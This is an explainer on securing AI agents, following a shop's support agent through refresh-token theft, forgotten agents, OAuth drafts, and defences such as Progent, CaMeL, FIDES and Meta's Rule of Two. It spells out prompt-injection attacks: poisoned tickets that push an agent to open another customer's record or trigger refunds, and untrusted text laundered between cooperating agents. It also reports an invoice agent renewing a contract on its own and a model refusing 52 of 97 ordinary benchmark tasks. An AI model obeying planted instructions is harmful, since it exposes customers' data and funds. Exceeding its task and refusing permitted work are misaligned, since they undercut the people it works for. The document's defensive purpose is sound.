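Suppose a thief copies the shop's refresh token and uses it at 10:05. The server gives the thief a replacement. At 10:10 the harness presents the original, and the server detects the reuse. The server cannot determine which of the two is the thief, but it can cancel all the refresh tokens in that series and require the employee to log in again.

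This works only if the harness presents the original refresh token again. If the agent has finished its work for good, that never happens, and the thief can keep renewing the access unnoticed. Refresh tokens stolen from forgotten agents are therefore especially useful to a thief.

### Forgotten agents and revocation

Forgotten agents appear to be common. The security vendor Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' production environments over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that about 76 per cent of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44 per cent for 180 days, though some of these do legitimate monthly or quarterly work. Nineteen per cent of the agents examined used keys or tokens that never expired and were written into their configuration.

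An attacker may not need to steal those keys. About a quarter of the dormant agents would start in response to an unsigned web request from outside the company, and they would still have their stored access. The figures come from the customers of one company that sells protection against such problems, so they may not be typical. They are still a good reason to disable an agent's credentials automatically after a period without use, with a longer period for the quarterly jobs.

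Few organisations seem to revoke old credentials reliably. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found valid in 2022, and more than 64 per cent still worked in January 2026. These secrets had already been published by accident, so their owners had more reason than most to replace them. A credential that expires after ten minutes stops working even if nobody remembers to revoke it.

Revocation is still necessary for refresh tokens and other long-lived credentials, but it does not always take effect immediately. Many services check an access token by its signature and expiry date, without contacting the authorization server, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. They could check every token with the authorization server (introspection), but this delays each request and makes the service fail when the authorization server is down. Kasselman and colleagues also describe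 alerts that the authorization server sends to services when it revokes a session or suspects a theft, after which the services must stop relying on cached tokens and decisions. With ten-minute tokens, a missed alert leaves at most ten minutes of access.

Cancelling only the access token achieves little if the refresh token, or the consent behind it, remains active. GitGuardian, in Help Net Security, advises companies to find out which applications depend on a credential before replacing it, since the replacement may otherwise cause an outage. Afterwards, the company should search its logs for new keys, accounts and role assignments that the attacker may have created. It should also test that the old credential no longer works, a check that would have revealed Cline's failed revocation.

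### Adopted standards and drafts

The basic limits have been available for years. Most of the work specific to agents was still in draft in late 2026.

| Specification | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | A new token for the next service, naming user and agent | Published IETF standard since 2020 |
| Resource Indicators (RFC 8707) | Naming the intended service | Published IETF standard since 2020 |
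| DPoP (RFC 9449) | Binding a token to a key | Published IETF standard since 2023 |
| MCP authorization | Rules for agents and tool servers | Industry specification, revised July 28, 2026; authorization itself is optional |
| Cross-app access | Letting a company's login service approve connections between applications | IETF working-group draft |
| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization | Combining existing standards for agents | IETF working-group draft, under a new name |
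| Workload credentials and proofs | Key-bound identities for programs | IETF working-group drafts |

The July revision of MCP tightened one check by requiring a client to confirm which authorization server sent a response whenever the response identifies the server. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, explains that this prevents a malicious authorization server from tricking the client into handing over a code that an honest server issued. Tabata points out that most of the other changes clarify how existing OAuth rules apply to MCP.

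Cross-app access could give a company's login service a say in which applications an agent connects to. At present, if the support manager connects an agent to the outside billing company, the two applications set up the connection directly, without involving the login service that the shop uses for both. In *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) propose that the agent's application send the login service proof of the manager's login. The login service would apply the shop's policy and, if that allowed the connection, sign a grant addressed to the billing company's authorization server. That server would then apply its own policy and issue the access token. Because the manager would see no consent screen, an attacker could not use one to trick her into approving the wrong application.

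The shop's administrators would have to decide well in her place. A rule that lets the support agent use the billing system might apply to hundreds of employees, none of whom would be asked again. The shop would also have to block the old direct route, or an employee could still connect an unapproved application on their own, as the Vercel employee did with Context.ai.

According to the developer Raj (2026) in *MCP Server Authentication in 2026*, an optional MCP extension based on this draft, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, was released on June 18. Companies that adopt it now may have to change their systems if the draft changes.

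An IETF working group on workload identity has adopted the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues, which began as an individual draft, according to the IETF's record. The proposal had broad support at the July meeting, though one participant objected that it confused the definitions of agents and workloads. It introduces no new protocol, but many other proposals do. Fletcher, with help from an AI model, counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation submitted to the IETF in the six months to June, including seven about how delegation should work. He said this was more than he could process. Kasselman told the same meeting that some of the work could help existing systems soon, while replacing infrastructure might take nearly a decade.

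In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper for a project on the identity and authorization of agents. The paper invites comments on the plan and does not set requirements.

A company can therefore use token exchange, audience checks and key binding to protect its agents without waiting for an agent standard. Its main difficulty will be finding providers that support all three.

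### The costs of narrow tokens

A service's provider decides how narrow its access tokens can be. The shop can ask for a token that covers one customer's record, but if the service offers only "read everything" and "change everything", the token will permit one or the other. Cline had the same problem with its marketplace tokens. A company can put its own server in front of such a service, accept narrow tokens there and keep the broad token on the server, but it then has one more store of valuable credentials to protect.

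Narrow scopes can also produce too many requests for consent. If the support manager had to approve a new token for each of 40 tickets in a morning, she would soon approve them without reading. A poisoned ticket could exploit this by making the agent attempt a refund. The refusal would then trigger a step-up request that looks like all the others. Dissanayaka notes that OAuth records consent when someone grants access, possibly hundreds of calls before the agent uses it, and cannot determine whether the person still wants the action. Having the authorization server issue tokens for routine lookups automatically, and ask the manager only about unusual or costly requests, would be more sensible.

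Kasselman and colleagues insist that when a user approves a request by clicking in the agent's own interface, the authorization server must turn that click into a grant it can verify. Otherwise, malicious code in the agent could claim an approval that nobody gave.

Short token lifetimes cause the most problems for long tasks. An agent that works for eight hours needs 48 ten-minute tokens. If the authorization server is unavailable for 15 minutes, the agent may stop halfway through, perhaps after cancelling an order but before issuing the refund. The harness can reduce this risk by renewing tokens early and by making each step safe to repeat.

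An agent that works overnight for someone who has gone home is a harder problem because it usually relies on a refresh token, the credential a thief would most want. At the July meeting, Paul Carlton presented a way to give programs such access without refresh tokens. Participants suggested several other mechanisms and a different working group, so there is no agreed replacement yet. Until then, the shop can bind the refresh token to a key, keep it in the broker, and limit it to the scopes the night's work requires.

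## Checking each action outside the model

Even a narrow, short-lived token shows only that the support agent may do something, not that the employee wants it done.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates this gap with an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. Its permissions may cover both the supplier and the amount, but renewing commits the company to a contract, which was not part of the agent's task. The agent infers on its own, with no attacker involved, that renewal would help.

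The shop therefore needs to check each action against the task. The check should run in ordinary software outside the model, because a poisoned ticket can influence anything the model decides.

### Why a low success rate is not a boundary

If training and filters make the support agent ignore 99 per cent of poisoned tickets, an attacker who sends 100 of them still has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, by the formula for repeated attempts.

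Improving the model helps less than one might hope, because the attacker can send more tickets:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The table is calculated as if attempts were independent, although an agent that ignores a ticket once will probably ignore an identical copy. But an average success rate of 1 per cent can include one wording that works nearly every time, and an attacker can search for it on their own copy of the model before sending anything to the shop.

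Very low attack success rates are also hard to confirm by testing. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks against agents using GPT-5.5 with no added defence, and none succeeded. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate still extends to 0.4 per cent, and at that rate an attacker has a one in three chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. They warn that attackers who adapt to the model may succeed more often than the fixed attacks in a benchmark.

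A fixed rule that lets the agent open only the ticket author's record blocks the thousandth attempt to open someone else's as reliably as the first. The hard part is writing the right rule for each task.

### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software of the same name that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids calls that meet them. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can carry on with the rest of the task.

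For a ticket from customer 4127, two rules would be enough. One allows a lookup if the customer number is 4127, and the other allows a reply on that ticket. A call to look up customer 5000 matches neither rule, so Progent blocks it even if the ticket persuaded the model to make it.

People can write rules that apply to every task, such as a ban on exporting the customer table. But nobody can write rules for each request in advance, so Progent has a language model write those from the user's task. Because the model has seen only the task and the list of tools at this point, an outsider's text cannot influence it.

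The agent may find out later that it needs more tools. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's weekly to-do email says. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to post a summary of recent messages to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent now needs access to other emails and to Slack. One of those emails contains a poisoned instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The model that updates the rules is given both the legitimate request and the malicious one, and may misjudge either one.

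Progent therefore checks each proposed update with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules P allow, a new set of rules P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing new. Any other update needs approval. The model could therefore limit Slack messages to the user's own account without asking anyone, but could not give itself permission to send email.

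This guarantee depends on the initial rules. If the employee asks the agent to answer the morning's tickets without mentioning customer 4127, the model's initial rules might allow lookups of every customer. The solver wouldn't reject them, because it checks only later changes. As with exchanged tokens, the harness should supply the customer number from the login session.

A later assessment, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), similarly criticizes the guarantees for depending heavily on correct and complete rules. It also warns that poisoned tool results may cause an update to relax those rules. The solver can detect such a change, but detection helps only if whoever has to approve the change rejects it.

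### A plan made before the agent reads the ticket

Progent lets an agent read a poisoned ticket and then blocks calls that break the rules. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) makes the plan before the agent reads any outside text.

CaMeL develops Willison's idea of dividing work between two language models. The privileged model receives only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions, and writes a short program for the task. The quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check each tool call against a security policy before executing it.

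At the shop, the program might look up the logged-in customer's record, have the quarantined model draft a reply from the ticket and the record, and post the draft. A poisoned ticket cannot add a lookup of customer 5000, because the program was complete before either model read the ticket.

The ticket can still affect what happens within the plan. If the program refunds an order whenever the quarantined model classifies the parcel as lost, a false ticket can trigger the refund. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. The ticket can also distort the text of the reply.

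Because the plan is fixed, an attacker can't add steps to it. Tracking the values limits what the planned steps can disclose. For example, a policy might forbid the program from emailing private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that also tracks data but does not need a complete plan in advance. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list who may read it.

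When FIDES combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is. Only people who may read both pieces may read the result. If S₁ and S₂ are the two sets of permitted readers, the result has the readers

S₁ ∩ S₂

The labels might look like this for a ticket from customer 4127:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Ticket | Untrusted | Customer 4127 and staff |
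| Order record of customer 4127 | Trusted | Customer 4127 and staff |
| Order record of customer 5000 | Trusted | Customer 5000 and staff |

The agent would then handle the ticket as follows:

1. The harness fetches the ticket. Its text would make the main model's context untrusted, so FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The main model requests the record of the logged-in customer. Nothing untrusted has influenced this request, so the policy allows it.
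3. A quarantined model without tools reads the ticket and the record and drafts a reply. The draft is untrusted, and customer 4127 and staff may read it.
4. The main model asks to post the draft. The policy requires a trusted decision and a trusted destination but accepts an untrusted message, so the reply goes out.

Now suppose a badly designed tool lets the poisoned ticket add customer 5000's record to the draft. Only staff may read both records. Customer 4127 would see the reply if it were posted, so the policy blocks it.

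The labels have to be right, though. Suppose an employee has left a billing system password in the notes on customer 4127's record. If the shop labels the whole record as readable by that customer, FIDES will let the agent send out the password. FIDES can label each field separately, but somebody at the shop has to realise that the notes need a stricter label.

Sometimes the main model needs information from the ticket to choose the next step. It can query the quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. The answer is still untrusted, but a policy may accept it because an answer restricted this way cannot contain an instruction. Costa and colleagues give the example of checking whether an email contains a meeting request before creating a calendar entry.

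### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings. Experimenters plant an attacker's instruction in the data a tool returns. They count how often the agent achieves the attacker's goal and how often it completes the user's task.

| Design | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it | Effect on ordinary tasks without an attack |
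|---|---:|---:|---|
| Progent, with GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change |
| FIDES, with GPT-4o | 152 attacks | 0 attacks | Completion fell from 84% to 50% |
| CaMeL on each of several cooperating agents, five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | Completion fell by 21.6 points on a separate benchmark |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the CaMeL test used a version of AgentDojo for several agents, and the FIDES completion figures are simple averages over the four settings.

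Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed expansion of Progent's rules to imitate a careless user, so the result does not measure Progent's guarantee. With the initial rules fixed for the whole task, 2.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, none did. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent with automatic approval reduced the share of successful attacks from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and hand-written rules stopped them all.

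FIDES had three successful attacks against it under the benchmark's scoring, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and reported zero because they judged them harmless or allowed by the policy. Their data labelling is a bigger concern. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every place an attack would appear. A shop has to label its data without knowing where an attacker will write, and will probably miss something.

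How many ordinary tasks are lost varies greatly with the kind of work. The right sequence of steps depended on what the agent read in only 5 per cent of the office tasks, against about 43 per cent in banking and Slack. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks most of these by design, because it cannot distinguish a payment request in a real bill from one that an attacker planted. A company whose agents mainly do such work would find FIDES very restrictive.

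Hiding untrusted text still helps agents complete more tasks. FIDES completed 50 per cent of tasks, while an ordinary agent with the same kind of policy but no hidden variables completed about 42 per cent. The gap grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

CaMeL also reduces task completion less in newer models. Across the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, it lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One reason for the drop is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's result before seeing it, so the researchers had to add a full description of each tool's output format.

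The two strongest models also had the least to gain from CaMeL on this benchmark. Without it, attacks succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, compared with 36.1 per cent against GPT-4.1. The case for using CaMeL with a current model therefore depends mostly on attacks that the benchmark does not contain. Based on the earlier calculation, these are probably worth taking seriously when an agent can publish software or move large sums, but protecting an agent that suggests meeting times may not be worth losing one task in seven.

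The benchmark may be losing some of its value. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks in the multi-agent version, even with no attack present. The researchers suspect that the model associates the environment with attacks. If so, the model's benchmark results may not show how it behaves in a real company.

### Separating the reader from the authority

CaMeL and FIDES both separate the model that reads untrusted text from the one that can act. A company can do the same without special software by dividing the work between two ordinary agents, as TrendAI suggests for sorting tickets.

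Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple test of whether an agent needs such a division. Meta lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these properties within a session. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise it. The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also covers changes such as refunds.

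Meta's examples show how a designer might remove one property. A travel assistant that searches the web and holds a user's private details must ask the user before it books anything. A research agent that browses freely gets no private data beyond the initial request. A coding agent with access to production systems reads only material from authors the company trusts.

An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. It might research something on the internet and then gain access to internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate externally. Poisoned text from the internet may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send out what it finds in the internal systems.

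The support agent has all three properties, because it reads tickets, opens customer records and posts replies. The shop could have an employee approve each reply, or it could limit the agent's access to the ticket author's own record, which the author is already allowed to see. Limiting access doesn't strictly satisfy the rule, since the record is still private, but it prevents the disclosure the shop worries about most.

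It can be hard to tell whether an agent has property B. Cline's triage agent appeared to have little sensitive access, but it could be used to reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software. A designer who counts only an agent's listed permissions could decide that it has two of the properties when an attacker could use it as though it had all three. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and does not replace it.

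Two separate agents still have to exchange information, and its form determines how much protection separating them gives. A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit and a priority from one to three carries at most about 1.6. Free text has no such limit and can contain a whole poisoned instruction.

However, the number of bits in an answer is a poor measure of its danger. A seven-digit customer number carries about 23 bits and cannot contain an instruction, but an attacker can use it to select any customer as the victim. A single bit is enough to approve a refund. Unless every possible value would be acceptable, the agent with authority should check the answer against a trusted source such as the login session.

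An agent's actions can also leak confidential information. Suppose an agent issues a refund only if a confidential fraud score is low. A customer who receives a refund learns that the score is low, although the agent never sent it. FIDES does not prevent this kind of leak. According to Costa and colleagues, preventing it would essentially mean forbidding an agent to take any publicly visible action after reading something secret.

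### Signed records of what the user asked for

None of these designs gives the billing system itself evidence of what the employee asked for. In his SC Media commentary, Nik Kale proposes a signed intent digest to provide it. When the employee makes a request, the harness computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the request and the operation it calls for, ties it to the session and signs it. The digest accompanies every tool call, and the tool refuses to act if the signature is invalid or the operation does not match.

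This would work well for a specific request. If the employee asks for a summary of a PDF, and hidden text in the PDF leads the agent to change a customer's email address, the tool would find that nobody had requested the change. It would work less well for a request to answer the morning's tickets, which may cover hundreds of lookups and some refunds. A lookup of customer 5000 would match the digest unless the digest also named the permitted customer. Something also has to translate the employee's sentence into a list of operations, and if a model does this, it may make the list too broad.

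Kale would also divide risky changes into a draft and a separate commit. The agent may draft a change to a customer's email address, but a second tool checks the session before saving it. He argues that this tool is safe because it does not rely on the model's reasoning, but its safety depends on what it checks. A tool that only confirms that the agent created the draft recently would also approve a malicious draft. The check needs evidence that a poisoned ticket cannot produce, such as the customer entering a code sent to the old address. Kale reports no test of either idea.

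### When to ask a person

Human approval can fill some of the gaps, but people have limited attention, so it makes most sense to require it for actions that extend an attacker's reach or are hard to undo. Granting access can give an attacker a lasting account. Publishing can put malicious software on other people's computers or make a secret public. Changing permissions can remove the limits on everything the agent does next.

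OpenAI also recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. The shop would lose most of the benefit of the agent if an employee had to check every message to a customer, so it might require checks only for refunds above a certain amount and changes to login details. OpenAI adds that approving a message before it goes out does not undo the agent's earlier reading of sensitive data, which might leak another way.

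An approver needs to see the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination. An employee who uses the support tool all day learns almost nothing from a request to allow it, but would easily see the problem in a request to send customer 5000's home address to customer 4127. Ordinary software should build the approval request from the actual tool call, since a poisoned ticket could shape any description the model writes. The approval should cover only that exact call, so the agent cannot change the recipient afterwards.

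The agent must not be able to change the approval settings, as the forged agent's builder did in AgentForger.

People often approve these prompts without much thought, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in its coding agent. This figure alone does not show carelessness, because most commands are probably safe.

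Hyrax reports in a blog post about Anthropic's results that human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and did not get worse as the session went on.

Anthropic used its data to justify making automatic review the default, and it benefits when customers let its agents work longer without interruption. The data also come from coding commands, so the result may not apply to an employee who sees three clearly worded refund requests a day. Still, with a catch rate of 5 per cent, a long series of prompts is hardly a safeguard.

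The classifier did much better than the testers, but it still missed 116 of the commands. If an attacker controls an agent and each dangerous command independently has an 11 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 69 per cent. A classifier seems a good choice for routine commands, as long as fixed rules still forbid the few actions that must never happen automatically.

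People should pay more attention to approval requests if they get fewer of them. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6 per cent of the proposed rule changes were expansions that needed approval. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts. Some of those rejections must be about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people do read plans. CaMeL produces a complete plan before it touches any data, so an employee could review the plan once instead of approving each step.

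### Reasonable checks that release a secret together

Suppose the shop approves two permissions separately. The support agent may read any order record, because reading changes nothing, and it may post replies without review, because most replies are harmless. Together, these permissions allow a poisoned ticket to make the agent publish another customer's address.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports July 2026 findings by Novee Security that pipelines for coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could fail in this way, and that the one for Anthropic's agent leaked secrets. Anthropic paid bounties and issued a series of patches, and Google gave its flaw the highest severity rating. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that all three vendors released mitigations and that Google also changed its trust model for runs without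 a person present.

Elad Meged, who did the research, argues that a harness often decides early that something is safe, and later components rely on that decision where it no longer holds. A command that only reads data is harmless if its output stays private, but not if the next step posts the output publicly. He recommends checking again at the point of use and advises companies to trace every path by which an agent's output reaches a later stage with different privileges.

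OpenAI similarly recommends testing tools in combination, such as access to sensitive data together with a way to send messages out. But an agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to test, and the order in which it uses them can matter too. It is more practical to start from the few tools that can publish, pay or grant access, and work backwards to everything that can supply their inputs. Labels make this easier because the list of a record's permitted readers stays attached to its contents, whichever tools the agent combines.

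But the labels can be lost when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each used CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants' data, which contained a poisoned instruction. A coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, so its privileged model read the poisoned instruction and added an email to an outside address.

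CaMeL worked as designed inside each agent, but text that was untrusted when it left the coordinating agent was treated as trusted when it arrived as part of a request. The researchers call this boundary laundering, and it accounted for all the attacks that still succeeded when they protected each agent separately. They had not configured any policies on where data could go. Such a policy might have blocked the email, but only if the third agent still had a record that the summary contained private data.

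They also prove that this weakness is general. Suppose a system has at least two agents, one of which can call the other, and at least one tool that returns untrusted data. If users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another tool or agent, then some request will let untrusted data change an agent's plan, even if every agent is secure on its own.

Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into trusted instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and data, which that model never sees. The interpreter rejects a request if any tool's output has influenced the instructions. It also keeps the record of each value's origin as the value moves between agents.

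None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against multi-CaMeL. On average, it completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than separate CaMeL agents, and less than one point fewer with the two strongest models. But the agents on both sides of an exchange have to follow the same protocol. If the shop's agent asks the outside billing company's agent for a refund, the shop can mark the customer's words as untrusted data, but it cannot make the billing company's agent treat them that way.
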